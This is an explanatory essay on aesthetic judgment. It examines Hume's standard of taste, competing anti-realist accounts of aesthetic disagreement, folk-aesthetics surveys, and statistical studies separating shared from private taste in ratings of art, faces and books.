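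Recruiting more readers does not help if they all share the same bias. Suppose each reader, on a hurried first reading, has a 60 per cent chance of choosing an ornate passage over a plain one that qualified judges would prefer on rereading. A single reader then chooses wrongly with a probability of 0.6, but the majority of 101 readers, choosing independently, is wrong with a probability of about 0.98. A larger sample reduces the effect of errors that vary from reader to reader, but it makes the result of a shared bias look more certain.

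### Are good judges just people who like good works?

Defining good works as those that good judges approve is circular if we can recognise good judges only by their liking good works. Peter Kivy, whom Kwok quotes, laid out the circle in 1967: good works are those approved by good critics, good critics are those with the five traits, and critics with the five traits are those who approve good works.

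Kivy answers that the last step fails for three of the traits, because we can define delicacy, lack of prejudice and good sense without mentioning good art. Zahrádka suggests that delicacy is above-average perception, lack of prejudice comes from an ability to judge impartially, and good sense is a sharp mind. We could test some of this directly by changing a word in a poem, or moving a detail from one chapter of a novel to another, and seeing which readers notice. Like the key at the bottom of the barrel, the change would show whose perception was accurate, and nobody would need to know beforehand whether the work was any good.

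Practice and comparison are harder to define in this way. Practice requires only experience with many works of one kind, but Hume describes comparison as weighing different degrees of excellence, which seems to require already knowing some excellent works. A defender of the view could instead require judges to know works that people in many periods and countries have admired. The definition would then rest on historical facts about who admired what, so it would no longer be circular, but past admirers would have some influence over who counts as qualified.

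According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, more recent writers see the problem as a regress rather than a circle. Somebody has to decide whether a critic's responses are delicate enough and whether she has made the right comparisons, and those decisions look like further judgments of value. Zahrádka thinks that words like "moving" and "plain" describe and evaluate at once, so when a delicate critic notices that a song is moving or a painting plain, we can't separate what she perceives from what she approves. The planted changes avoid this problem only because they test whether readers notice ordinary details, such as a missing word, rather than a loss of force.

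The more serious worry is that the list of traits is arbitrary, even if it isn't circular. Zahrádka regards Hume's five traits as one programme of aesthetic education among many. He contrasts Hume's programme with the values of the Baule people of West Africa, who, he reports, value art for depicting ideals such as health, cleanliness and diligence. He doubts that a consensus produced by Hume's programme has any more authority than one produced by another. The best reply is that most of the traits guard against errors that a judge would admit by her own standards. A reader who praised the plain passage without realising that the father was gone would probably want to reconsider, and so would a juror who found she had favoured a friend, whatever kind of art they had grown up with. The reply is weaker for the trait of comparison, because the works a person has compared depend heavily on where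 she learned to read. Readers brought up on different traditions could satisfy every other requirement and still disagree.

### Why care what such judges enjoy?

An ordinary reader may accept that qualified judges exist and still wonder why their preferences should matter to her. If they enjoy books she would find duller than the ones she already enjoys, it is unclear why she should read those books or try to become more like the judges. Levinson calls this the "real problem" with Hume's standard.

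Levinson starts with masterpieces, works that have pleased many kinds of people over a very long time. He takes this as a sign that they offer unusually rewarding experiences. A critic who can fully appreciate them has shown that she can have such experiences, so the other works she recommends will probably offer them too. Levinson calls such critics our best "barometers" of artistic value. Readers who want rewarding experiences therefore have a practical reason to try what these critics recommend, and perhaps to train their own taste so that they can enjoy it.

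Zahrádka objects that a work becomes a masterpiece because earlier critics recommended it, so we still have to ask what qualified those critics. Levinson can answer that a work's survival depends on more than critics, but this answer works only if lasting fame is evidence of quality. Kwok objects instead that Hume need not answer Levinson's question. Hume's critics want to judge works correctly, not to maximize their enjoyment, and a true judge may even enjoy a lesser work more than a better one. Whether an individual would gain by retraining her taste depends on her education, her leisure and the effort required.

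Riggle (2015), in *On the Aesthetic Ideal*, explains the reader's reluctance more sympathetically. He imagines Oliver, who loves Proust and Radiohead and is fairly indifferent to Mozart. An ideal critic offers to perfect Oliver's taste and open all the world's beauty to him, and Oliver hesitates. Riggle is not convinced by Alexander Nehamas's view that a world in which everyone loved the same things would be a nightmare, because if he genuinely loved what everyone else loved, every song would delight him. He thinks Oliver fears losing his attachment to particular works, which resembles losing touch with close friends. Riggle also quotes the painter Charles Burchfield, who loved the countryside around his house and did not envy the Italians their skies.

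Levinson's answer therefore gives a reason to readers who want to widen their taste, and a much weaker one to those who are happy with the taste they have. This is a problem for treating the ideal critic as a model of how to live. It does little to undermine the biconditional, which concerns what makes a work good and leaves open whether a particular person ought to read it. Carroll, for example, can enjoy horror novels that he considers no good without contradicting himself.

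### Ovid at twenty, Tacitus at fifty

Hume admits that qualified judges will sometimes disagree even when none of them is at fault, because they differ in temperament and in the manners and opinions of their age and country. A passionate man of twenty may like Ovid's love poems best, but prefer Horace at forty and perhaps the historian Tacitus at fifty. Hume says we choose a favourite author as we choose a friend, and no standard can decide between such preferences. Another of his examples closely fits the two coat passages. One man's ear is "entirely turned towards conciseness and energy", while another man delights in "copious, rich, and harmonious expression".

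If equally qualified judges disagree, the biconditional appears to give no answer. Hume replies that these differences affect how strongly people approve of a work, but are not enough to blur all the boundaries between beauty and deformity. He adds that a critic may like comedy best but is wrong to approve of nothing else. In the same way, the man of forty can prefer Horace and still recognise that Ovid is superb. Levinson similarly argued in 2010 that ideal critics agree on how much works are worth, but may prefer different works of equal worth.

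Both replies require that a judge can approve of a work without liking it, which is awkward for Hume because he derives beauty from feeling. When a man of fifty says that Ovid is as good as ever, although the poems no longer move him, he must be relying on his memory or on what he supposes other readers feel. This is sensible, and people say the same about books they loved as children. But he is then predicting how qualified judges respond rather than reporting his own response as one.

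In other disagreements, one person approves and the other doesn't. Zahrádka describes a colleague who had a wall of her living room painted red. They see the same colour, but she loves it and he finds it tasteless and aggressive. The literary theorist Barbara Herrnstein Smith found that her own judgments varied in this way. She wrote that almost every Shakespeare sonnet had seemed to her a source of intense literary experience at one time and clumsy or bland at another. Conditions C can exclude judgments made when someone is tired or distracted, but if she was calm and attentive both times, they don't determine which judgment should count.

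Hume is less tolerant where morality is involved. He expects readers to make allowances for old customs, such as princesses who fetch their own water. But he thinks a poem has a real flaw if it presents cruelty without disapproval, and that a reader neither can nor should adopt the outlook of its first audience. So if judges from societies with different moral views disagreed about a work, he might not consider the disagreement blameless. The biconditional would then need a moral requirement in T, and people would dispute that requirement as much as the poem.

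### Homer and the test of time

Hume's main evidence that sound judges converge is the fame of Homer, who had pleased audiences in Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier and was still admired in Paris and London. Hume says that authority or prejudice can make a bad poet fashionable, but that the poet's reputation fades once foreigners and later generations examine the work.

Robson's *Aesthetic Testimony and the Test of Time* explains why long-standing agreement might be better evidence of quality than any single critic's opinion. Individual judgments are vulnerable to accidents. In one study he cites, the randomly assigned order in which musicians performed at a competition had a critical effect on their success. Such an accident cannot explain why people have admired *Oedipus* for more than two thousand years. Nor can personal ties to Sophocles or the play's novelty explain why people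 admire it today. Different periods also have different biases, so a judgment that lasts through many periods probably does not depend on the biases of any one.

Robson qualifies the test in several ways. Failure to last is no evidence of poor quality, because a good work can be lost to fire, neglect or prejudice against its author. The test also requires lasting approval, not just attention. William McGonagall's poem on the Tay Bridge disaster is still in print more than a century after his death because readers enjoy how bad it is. The test is also fallible. Hume thought Addison was as obviously superior to Bunyan as Milton was to Ogilby, but Robson observes that most critics now rank Bunyan above Addison.

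A sceptic will say that works last because institutions keep repeating them. Smith argues that people with cultural power tend to belong to established classes or to serve them, so the texts that survive tend to support establishment ideologies. Pierre Bourdieu's work on taste and social class raises a similar suspicion about the judges themselves. Zahrádka doubts that ideology explains much of the selection, and cites Willie van Peer's comparison of Shakespeare's *Romeo and Juliet* with Arthur Brooke's 1562 poem on the same story. Brooke moralised and urged obedience to the social order, but Shakespeare's version entered the canon. A single pair of works, one of them by Shakespeare, is weak evidence about canons in general. Robson argues more broadly that most works privileged people made in support of the established order have also been forgotten, so supporting it cannot be what distinguishes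 the survivors. Such support could still have been necessary for a work to enter the canon.

Repeated exposure could also create a liking that critics mistake for a response to quality. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes a 2003 experiment in which the psychologist James Cutting briefly showed students Impressionist paintings, the lesser-known ones four times as often as the famous ones. Robson reports that the students came to prefer the paintings they had seen more often, in many cases without knowing they had seen them before. Cutting concluded that museums and publishers help maintain the canon simply by keeping its images in public view.

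Meskin and colleagues ran a similar experiment with landscapes by the popular American artist Thomas Kinkade, which they expected to be bad, and, for contrast, landscapes by the Pre-Raphaelite John Everett Millais. In the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, reports that people liked Kinkade's paintings less after repeated exposure and Millais's more. If repetition always increased liking, they should have come to like Kinkade's more too. The result fits what Hume said about florid and superficial beauty, but the experiment used only one painter of each kind, and something other than poor quality may have made people tire of Kinkade's paintings.

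Long agreement also counts for more when critics judge independently, because a critic who copies another adds nothing to his opinion. Robson accepts that critics influence one another, but he points out that later generations often overturn reputations, which they wouldn't do if they were merely copying. The agreement about Homer is impressive because his admirers have disagreed about so much else. Fifty years on the same school syllabus is much weaker evidence of a novel's quality, because most of its readers did not choose it and many learned that it was a classic before they opened it.

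### When two qualified panels split

A publisher assembles two panels of ten to compare the passages about the coat. All the members read widely, have no connection with the author, and have noticed small changes planted in other texts. They read both passages on several days. The first panel prefers the plain passage by nine to one, and the second prefers the ornate passage by eight to two.

Hume would look for a defect in the judges before accepting that the split was blameless. Some members of the second panel may have missed how much the mother's small action implies. Members of the first may have cut similes from manuscripts for so many years that they now dislike every simile. If the panels agree after discussion and another reading, the biconditional gives a definite answer, and some of the original votes were misleading evidence.

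But perhaps nobody finds a defect, and the first panel likes concise prose while the second likes rich prose. The plain passage leads by eleven votes to nine overall, but that total depends on whom the publisher happened to invite. A third panel that voted like the second would put the ornate passage ahead by seventeen to thirteen. Judges with traits T would then have no single preference, so on this view neither passage is better.

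It doesn't follow that the passages are equally good. If they were, slightly improving one word of the plain passage should make it the better of the two, but the second panel would probably still prefer the ornate one. Levinson's idea of equal worth would fit only if the panellists, when asked about merit instead of preference, agreed that the two were equally good.

The publisher could add temperament to T and say that the plain passage is better by the standard of qualified readers who like concision. This may well be true, but it is a claim about one kind of reader, and each added trait brings it closer to "I like it more". Other verdicts don't need this restriction. If members of both panels approve of both passages and differ only over which they prefer, both passages are good, and a reader who dismisses either as incompetent is mistaken. If all twenty also rank the passage about the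 uncle's ladder last, that is strong evidence that it is worse than the other two, even if many people enjoy it.

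## Views on which no shared fact exists

If two panels of qualified readers can disagree about the coat passages without either being wrong, a sceptic will ask why anyone expected there to be a fact about quality. Hume reports the sceptic's argument that feelings, unlike opinions, represent nothing, so every feeling about a poem is right and nobody should try to correct anyone else's. On this view, a feeling marks only a fit between the object and the mind that responds to it, so looking for a poem's real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweetness of a dish that tastes sweet to one person and bitter to another.

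The argument has gaps. If feelings represent nothing, they are neither right nor wrong, just as an itch is neither. It also doesn't follow that we should leave other people's feelings alone, since we often try to cheer people up without thinking that moods are true or false. The sceptic also needs a premise about language, because a reader's sentence "it is a great poem" might state a fact even if her pleasure in the poem represents nothing. Philosophers who deny that there is a shared fact about quality hold four main positions on what she is doing when she says this.

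### Four accounts of one dispute

Suppose Ruth says that Keats's sonnet on Chapman's Homer is a great poem, and Daniel says that it isn't. According to simple subjectivism, Ruth is reporting that she likes the sonnet and Daniel that he doesn't. Both reports are probably true, but they do not contradict each other, any more than "I'm hungry" contradicts another person's "I'm not". Subjectivists also have trouble with Carroll, who enjoys horror novels that he thinks are no good. On their view, he would be saying that he likes the novels and that he doesn't.

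Andow (2021), in *Further exploration of anti-realist intuitions about aesthetic judgment*, describes an extreme view of this kind, on which a person who judges something beautiful is correct as long as it seems beautiful to her. Ruth could then be mistaken only about her own feelings. Her teacher's admiration for the sonnet might lead her to believe she likes it, until she notices that she never wants to reread it. Her taste could change, but it could not become more accurate. She could learn from Daniel if he pointed out something in the poem, or if their tastes usually matched, but he could never show her that she was wrong to like it. A subjectivist can relax this view by saying that Ruth reports what she would like after a careful reading, which she could easily get wrong. Even then, she and Daniel would each be making a claim only about themselves.

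Relativists about truth, most notably Max Kölbel and John MacFarlane, try to preserve the contradiction. They hold that Ruth asserts exactly what Daniel denies, but that the claim is true or false only relative to a standard of taste. It is true by Ruth's standard and false by Daniel's, so their disagreement is faultless, meaning that neither is mistaken.

This view differs from the simpler one that "great" is short for "great by my standard". Cova and Pain, in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, compare "great" on the simpler view to "the drug store is on the left", which leaves out whose left the speaker means. Two people arguing about the drug store will stop once they notice that they are facing each other. But Ruth and Daniel may know that their standards differ and still go on arguing.

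Critics doubt that faultless disagreement is coherent. Daniel has to assess Ruth's claim by some standard, and by his own it is false. So he seems committed to saying that she believes something false, which sounds like a fault. MacFarlane answers by separating two kinds of fault. Ruth's belief is false as Daniel assesses it, but she broke no rule in forming it, because it was true by her own standard. This makes the view consistent, although "faultless" now means less than it first appeared to. Ordinary speakers seem comfortable with something similar. Cova's *Experimental philosophy of aesthetics* describes a study by Murray in which people imagined disagreeing with someone who had called a thing beautiful or delicious. Most were willing to say that they disagreed without calling the other person's judgment incorrect.

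Tim Sundell explains such disputes without appealing to relative truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy of Art and Aesthetics* (2024), he thinks people who argue over whether a work is beautiful are also negotiating which standard to use. If Ruth and Daniel are editing an anthology together, they need to settle what counts as great for their purposes, so they have something to argue about even if each is using the word "great" correctly.

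For a relativist, Ruth's verdict can be false by her own standard, for example if she values control and has overlooked a slack line. She can get better at applying her standard and can learn from anyone who shares it. It is harder to say whether the standard itself has improved. At forty she may reject the verdicts she gave at twenty as false by her new standard, but she could do the same if her taste had become cruder.

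Expressivists deny that Ruth is describing anything, even herself. When she says "it is a great poem", she expresses admiration, much as "ouch" expresses pain, and she also presses Daniel to share it. Their attitudes clash, like those of two people in a car who want different radio stations. Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019) point out in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* that this account fits the way critics give reasons. A critic points to features of a work, hoping the other person will come to see it as she does.

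Daniel may have taken the sonnet to be about sea voyages, and he may begin to admire it if Ruth explains that the "realms of gold" in its first line are books. Cova and Pain give the example of a pun that seems unfunny until a friend explains it. They also compare a verdict based on a misreading to anger based on a false belief, which is uncalled for even though anger is neither true nor false. So an expressivist can accept that Ruth's admiration is misplaced and that Daniel helps it become better informed. Some expressivists, called quasi-realists, also want to explain why it makes sense for her to say "I might be wrong about this poem". They suggest she is admitting that her admiration might not survive a change she would regard as an improvement, such as a more patient reading.

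Expressivists have more difficulty with sentences in which nobody expresses the attitude. An editor who dislikes the sonnet can still say "if it is a great poem, we should include it." Yet "great" seems to mean the same here as it does in Ruth's verdict, because that verdict and the editor's sentence together imply that the editors should include the poem. Philosophers still dispute whether any expressivist account of such sentences succeeds.

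Error theorists agree with realists that Ruth is claiming a fact that holds for everyone, but they think no such fact exists, so her claim is false. Daniel's statement that the sonnet isn't great is true, but only because no poem is great, just as "she isn't a witch" is true because no one is a witch. If he adds that it is a bad poem, he is as mistaken as Ruth. Cova and colleagues cite two versions of this view. J. L. Mackie thought that people project values onto the world and believe they have discovered them there. Gérard Genette thought that we mistake our own enjoyment for a property of the work. On either version, everyone who praises a poem is mistaken, however well she reads. A judge can still get better at noticing patterns or predicting what will move readers, and can learn these skills from others. An error theorist who edited a magazine would have to choose poems on some such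 basis.

Zangwill complains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people adopt relativism because it seems tolerant, but that relativists put their own judgments beyond criticism. This objection is fair to simple subjectivism but less fair to the other positions, since relativists and expressivists can explain how Ruth might have judged badly, and error theorists think she certainly did.

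### Milton against Ogilby

Hume's first reply to the sceptic was that nobody takes seriously a reader who ranks Ogilby as Milton's equal. Each of the four positions can accommodate this. A subjectivist can say that nearly everyone who has read both poets prefers Milton, so "Milton is better" is true for almost anyone who says it. Hume admits that some people prefer Ogilby, and says only that no one pays attention to them. A relativist can add that no standard in serious use puts Ogilby first. An expressivist would expect people to ridicule a preference that goes against an attitude they hold strongly and want others to share. An error theorist must deny that Milton is the better poet, which sounds absurd, but he can add that Milton is better by the standards critics use, just as someone who doesn't believe in the Greek gods can say that Zeus is more powerful than Hermes.

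These replies explain why people agree about Milton. They explain less well why we think Ogilby's admirers are missing something, and would still be missing it if they were the majority. An expressivist can say this because she can disapprove now of a future in which everyone loves Ogilby, whereas a simple subjectivist has to say that nobody in that future would be making a mistake.

But Hume was just as sure that Addison was better than Bunyan, and most critics now rank them the other way, so a strong sense that a ranking is absurd is not reliable evidence of a fact. Even if some lopsided comparisons have correct answers, close ones may not. Someone could think that Milton is in fact better than Ogilby and that there is no fact about which of the coat passages is better.

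### What people say when someone disagrees

Realists often argue from the premise that people claim a shared fact when they call something beautiful, and error theorists need the same premise. Cova and Pain tested it in Paris. In each of their first two studies, 30 people read fifteen short disagreements between two friends. In one, the friends hear a nightingale, and one calls the singing beautiful while the other says it definitely isn't. Participants could answer that only one friend was right, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to speak of correctness because everyone is entitled to an opinion. Nine disagreements in the first study were about the beauty of artworks, natural things or people, and nine in the second were about ugliness. The others were about plain facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, or about food and touch, such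 as whether pasta with ketchup is good.

For plain facts, most participants said that one friend was right and the other was not. They gave that answer much less often for beauty and ugliness, where it was not significantly more common than for food and touch. In a third study, 20 new participants thought of an artwork they found beautiful and imagined meeting someone who denied that it was beautiful. Only two said that one person would be right and the other wrong.

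Those 80 people were mostly Parisian students, so Cova and colleagues put a similar question to 2,392 people in 19 countries. Seven per cent answered that only one person was correct, 41 per cent that both were, and 52 per cent that neither was. The first answer was the least popular in every region, though its share ranged from 4.8 per cent in Europe to 22 per cent in South and Southeast Asia. The question asked about someone who "does not find" the thing beautiful, which may have encouraged respondents to think of personal reactions. In a version where one person said a painting was beautiful and the other said it was not, 23 per cent of an American sample answered that only one was correct.

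Most of these questions were about beauty and single objects, whereas Hume's examples compare writers of very different merit. Goodwin and Darley, whose results Cova and Pain report, asked whether it was true, false or just an opinion that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown. Eighty-four per cent called it an opinion, and 96 per cent said the same of the claim that Miles Davis was a better musician than Britney Spears. These results are the closest to creative quality, and they do not suggest that people become realists when the gap in merit is large.

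Zangwill objects that the surveys confuse being correct with being justified. Someone who guesses that it is raining may say something true, but we would hesitate to call her right. Participants who thought neither friend had good grounds might therefore have chosen the last answer, even if they believed there was a fact about the nightingale. Cova tested this by adding the answer that there is a single truth but neither person can know it. For a dispute over whether Caesar ate soup on his twenty-first birthday, 45.8 per cent chose this answer, so the confusion Zangwill describes does occur. For a dispute over whether the *Mona Lisa* is beautiful, only 2.8 per cent did. Another 2.8 per cent said one person was right and the other wrong, 41.1 per cent said both were right because it depends on the person or situation, and 40.2 per cent said there was no fact of the matter.

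Other wordings produce more divided results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, when Cova asked who had said something true, 40 per cent said only one person had, compared with 71 per cent for a dispute over whether an object was made of steel. Andow reports a study about Van Gogh's sunflower paintings in which 48 per cent agreed with at least one statement implying that one of two speakers was wrong.

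Zangwill also thinks that people are poor at describing their own thinking. He mentions beginners in moral philosophy who say every moral view is as correct as any other and then condemn people who disagree. Contesi, Terrone and colleagues argue in *The Problem of Taste to the Experimental Test* that philosophers have always known that people call taste subjective when asked. The puzzle is that the same people still argue about books and defer to experts, which the surveys did not test. Pietroiusti replies in *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism* that, by Zangwill's own account, people who are confident in a verdict consciously think the opposite verdict is incorrect, which is close to what the surveys asked about.

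Behaviour is also hard to interpret. In one study that Cova describes, most people distinguished good taste from bad, but they were also willing to do so for food and wine. The surveys therefore weaken any argument for realism or error theory that assumes everyone treats verdicts about beauty as factual. They cannot show that there are no facts about beauty, because most people could be wrong about that.

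### Taste and social position

Another kind of sceptic tries to explain why people hold the standards they do without assuming that any of those standards is correct. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu did this in *Distinction* (1979), using surveys of about 1,200 people in France in the 1960s. He found that preferences varied with education and class. When people chose from a list of musical works, university teachers and artists tended to pick Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier*, while manual workers more often picked the *Blue Danube*.

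According to Bourdieu, children in educated families become familiar with difficult art early, and schools reward this familiarity, which other people mistake for natural talent. He called the familiarity cultural capital because people can turn it into jobs and respect. He thought these people show that they are free from practical pressures by preferring form to subject matter, and set themselves apart from those who enjoy easy pleasures by despising such pleasures. They need not intend any of this, because they acquired the taste so early that it feels like seeing what is good.

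Research on guilty pleasures fits part of this account. Cova and Goffin studied people who felt bad about enjoying certain works. Cova reports that participants worried that the person they aspired to be would not enjoy such things, or that others would think less of them. Their discomfort was not linked to the works' lack of merit. This suggests that people treat taste as a sign of what they are like, but it does not show that class produced the taste.

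*Friendly And Hostile Analogies For Taste*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, considers several analogies for taste, including physics, priesthood, fashion and grammar. If taste is like physics, experts know something that lay people get wrong. Alexander finds this mysterious because physics is about matter and energy, and it is unclear what taste would be about. If taste is like a priesthood, experts have learned elaborate purity rules and feel real disgust when someone breaks one, but the rules mean nothing to outsiders. Fashion has rules with unconvincing justifications. People say that white socks jar with black shoes, though they admire a white shirt with a black tie. Fashion also moves in cycles, because stylish people abandon a signal once everyone has copied it. In grammar, "he goed" would be more regular than "he went", but it makes English speakers wince.

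Alexander is most sympathetic to the idea that taste is like a priesthood whose rules have partly fake justifications. One of his reasons is that sophisticated people admired Beaux-Arts architecture in 1930 and laughed at it by 1950, too soon for human nature to have changed. He adds that experts often despise each other's favourites, that political quarrels decided some of the principles of modern architecture, and that hoaxes and blind tests have embarrassed experts. He gives little weight to the distress people feel at tasteless work, because they feel the same distress at bad grammar.

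In a follow-up post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) carried in May, he distinguishes eight things that people run together when they discuss taste, including immediate sensory delight, novelty, trained attention to composition, and political message. These distinctions make it less plausible that a single explanation could debunk all of taste. For example, fashion could explain why architects dropped a style without explaining why visitors feel awe in a cathedral.

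His next post, Astral Codex Ten's *Three Model Organisms For Taste*, uses flags as a simple case. Enthusiasts hold that a flag should have no text, that a child should be able to draw it, and that white or yellow should separate colours such as red and blue. They argue that soldiers had to recognise flags through smoke and that seamstresses had to sew them by hand. Alexander replies that these needs have mostly disappeared, and that many medieval flags were more elaborate than the rules allow. He thinks the rules survive because anything else looks wrong to people who have learned them. He admits that he too dislikes work that goes for an easy win, and he is unsure how to reconcile this with his suspicion of taste.

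One reply to Alexander is that taste is indeed most like grammar, but that this is no reason to dismiss it. Languages have different grammars, each consistent and none more correct than the others, yet a person can make real mistakes in any of them. Similarly, a critic might judge that a building fails as brutalism, even if brutalism is neither better nor worse than the Gothic style. This view is close to relativism, with quality judged by the standards of each style.

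The comparison with grammar explains how a convention can be arbitrary in origin and still make some judgments incorrect. It explains less about quality, because grammar only separates permissible sentences from impermissible ones, and most permissible sentences are dull. The passage about the uncle's ladder follows every rule of plain prose that the plain coat passage follows, yet almost nobody would think it is as good.

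### Does a social origin make a standard false?

Suppose an editor prefers the plain coat passage because educated people of her generation learned to distrust similes. Her preference might still be correct, just as learning arithmetic to get a better job doesn't make a person's sums wrong.

The social origin of a verdict can remove a reason for trusting it. If a reader would have learned to distrust similes whether or not they harmed the prose, her distrust is no evidence that they do. Bourdieu's surveys found a link between class and preference, but they don't show that preferences form this way. Educated families give their children practice in reading difficult works as well as a reason to look down on people without that practice, and either could produce the link. Hiding writers' names would only partly separate these explanations, because a reader who had learned to dislike similes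 would still dislike them in a blind test. A more informative test would give readers from other backgrounds plenty of time with prose with and without similes, without telling them which kind experts admire, and see whether their preferences moved in the same direction.

Sometimes people can test the reason for a rule directly. For example, anyone can check whether simple flags are easier to recognise at a distance, whatever the motives of the people who first recommended simplicity. If they are, the rule makes sense for flags used on a battlefield but may be pointless for flags shown on a website.

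Readers who love ornate prose also acquired their taste socially, perhaps from school anthologies or their parents' books. If a social origin were enough to discredit a standard, it would discredit theirs too. A sceptic who relies on social origins alone is therefore arguing against all taste, which gives no reason to trust popular taste over expert taste.

How much the editor's history matters also depends on what quality is. If quality consists in what qualified judges would approve, a rule she follows only for status is a prejudice, and her verdict should not count until she has set it aside. If there is no shared fact about quality, her history cannot show that she has missed one. She might still decide she does not want a taste she acquired by learning to look down on other readers.

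## How far judges agree, and what agreement shows

Hume expected people with sound taste to agree about most works, and Bourdieu found that preferences follow class and education. Psychologists and literary scholars have since measured how much judgments vary from person to person by collecting large numbers of ratings, mostly from people whom Hume would not have called true judges. The results show how much taste people have in common, but not how good the works are.

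### Splitting a rating into parts

Suppose many readers rate many short passages from 1 to 7, and the average rating is 4. The plain passage about the coat averages 4.5. Ruth rates passages a point higher than most people do, so we would expect her to give this one 5.5, but she gives it 7. The extra 1.5 points may come from a lasting fondness for the passage, perhaps because her mother kept a coat like that, or she may just have been in a good mood.

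Her one rating cannot show which. If she rates the passage again a week later and gives it another 7, she probably has a lasting fondness for it. If she gives it a 5, the first rating was probably an accident. By repeating this with many readers and passages, researchers can estimate how large each part is in general. They measure the spread of the ratings by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and divide it up:

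total variance = works + judges + judge–work pairings + noise

The variance between works reflects the taste that judges share. The variance between judges reflects generosity, since some people give high marks to everything. The variance between pairings of judge and work is private taste, the stable preferences peculiar to each judge, such as Ruth's fondness for the coat. Noise is the variation that does not repeat when a judge rates the same work again. If each judge rates each work only once, private taste and noise cannot be separated.

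It matters whether noise or private taste causes more of the disagreement. If Ruth and Daniel disagree about a poem only because of noise, their verdicts should move closer together when each averages several readings. If they disagree because of private taste, they will still disagree after averaging, like Hume's readers, one of whom prefers Ovid and another Tacitus.

### Paintings, faces and buildings

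Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, collected the repeat ratings that this method needs. They showed 95 women, mostly psychology undergraduates in Vienna, 100 abstract paintings and 100 men's faces. The women rated how much they liked each painting and how attractive they found each face, and did the same again a week later. The researchers asked about half of them to follow their own taste and the rest to predict what other people would like. Among the women who followed their own taste, the variance divided like this:

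| Source of variation | Abstract paintings | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Image (shared taste) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Judge–image pairing (private taste) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Judge (generosity) | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Noise | 22.6% | 18.2% |

Small differences between the two sessions make up the rest. Leder and colleagues divide private taste by the sum of private and shared taste, which gives 74 per cent for paintings and 36 per cent for faces. If differences in how generously people rate also count as private taste, the figures rise to 79 and 44 per cent. They report rounded figures between the two versions, with private taste making up about 75 per cent of taste in abstract art and 40 per cent in faces. These are shares of taste after removing noise, rather than of all the variation in the ratings.

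In the ratings of paintings, 69 per cent of the variance came from neither the painting nor the judge's tendency to rate high or low overall. The researchers could tell that about two-thirds of this was stable only because they held a second session a week later. Some of the women may have remembered their earlier ratings, though, and their preferences may not be stable over longer periods.

The women who predicted other people's taste were much more accurate for faces than for abstract paintings. Their average ratings correlated with those of the women who followed their own taste at 0.98 for faces and 0.64 for paintings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. People seem to know the common standard for faces but have only a rough idea of one for abstract art. However, the women answered only about a third of the questions on an art quiz correctly, so the study cannot show whether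 people who know a lot about abstract painting share a standard for it.

Abstract paintings may also be an extreme case. Leder and colleagues suggest that a Pollock might remind one person of an untidy desk and another of an untidy life. Readers of the coat passages at least agree that somebody has kept a coat. But art that depicts things also divides people. Vessel, Maurer and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains*, measured preferences for images of faces, landscapes, building exteriors and interiors, and artworks. People shared much of their taste in faces and landscapes but differed strongly over buildings and art. In a second experiment, the same people judged both landscapes and building exteriors. They agreed more about the landscapes, although their ratings of the two were equally reliable, so noise does not explain the difference.

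Vessel and colleagues suggest that people process faces and landscapes similarly because these matter to nearly everyone's behaviour in similar ways, while buildings and artworks draw on each person's own experience. If this is right, people agree about faces largely because the people themselves are alike. Few would conclude from this that the attractiveness of faces is more a matter of fact than the quality of paintings.

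### Half a million book ratings

For books, the largest study is *Are some books better than others?* (Rosenbusch and Korthals, 2025), a preprint based on 624,320 reviews from Goodreads, where readers give books one to five stars. Of these, 566,121 were star ratings from 67,012 users on 49,674 books, and the rest were written reviews. Differences between books accounted for 3.5 per cent of the variance in star ratings, and differences between raters for 30.3 per cent. Rosenbusch and Korthals write that reviews carry up to ten times as much information about the reviewer as about the book.

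The 30 per cent reflects differences in raters' generosity, not private taste, because the statistical model assigns each rater a single number that raises or lowers all her ratings equally. A user who gives every book five stars adds to this figure without preferring any book to another. Any private taste is in the remaining 66 per cent, along with noise, and the two cannot be separated without repeat ratings. If we set generosity aside, books account for about 5 per cent of the variation that is left, so two people's ratings of the same books would correlate at only about 0.05.

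Rosenbusch and Korthals checked whether casual or careless users were masking stronger agreement. When they removed everyone who had given every book the same rating, the share of variance due to books rose only to 4.3 per cent. When they kept only ratings by people who had already liked at least two books of the same genre, it was 3.9 per cent. Experience made more difference, with books accounting for 7.7 per cent of the variance and raters for 18.2 per cent among the 5,464 users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews. Two such reviewers' ratings would correlate at about 0.09, again setting aside differences in generosity.

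Rosenbusch and Korthals also used a language model to mark whether each of 26,699 fiction reviews mentioned, for example, feeling bored, confused or addicted. A reviewer was about one and a half times as likely to mention feeling addicted to a book if another reviewer of that book had done so, and about twice as likely if she had said so about another book. They speculate that readers apply different criteria, rather than just weighing the same ones differently. The pattern could also arise because some people use the same few phrases in every review.

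*Are Some Books Better Than Others?* (2026), the published version, rewords the preprint's main claims. The preprint says that the contents of professionally published books do not predict a random reader's enjoyment. The published abstract says instead that the average response to a book does not predict it, and replaces "up to ten times more" information about the reviewer with "substantially more". The new wording is more accurate, because a book's contents can matter a great deal to every reader and hardly change the average. For example, a novel's long chapters on whaling could delight half its readers and bore the other half. The revised claim is still slightly too strong, since the average does weakly predict individual ratings.

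Both versions conclude that "extreme perspectivism" is a justifiable position in research on literary quality. On this view, a rating measures a book's quality only for the person who gave it. The figures give reason not to rely on a stranger's rating, but they are much weaker evidence that no book is better than another, because Goodreads users don't have to prove that they have read a book, or that they read it twice and in a calm state of mind.

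### The books that publishers reject

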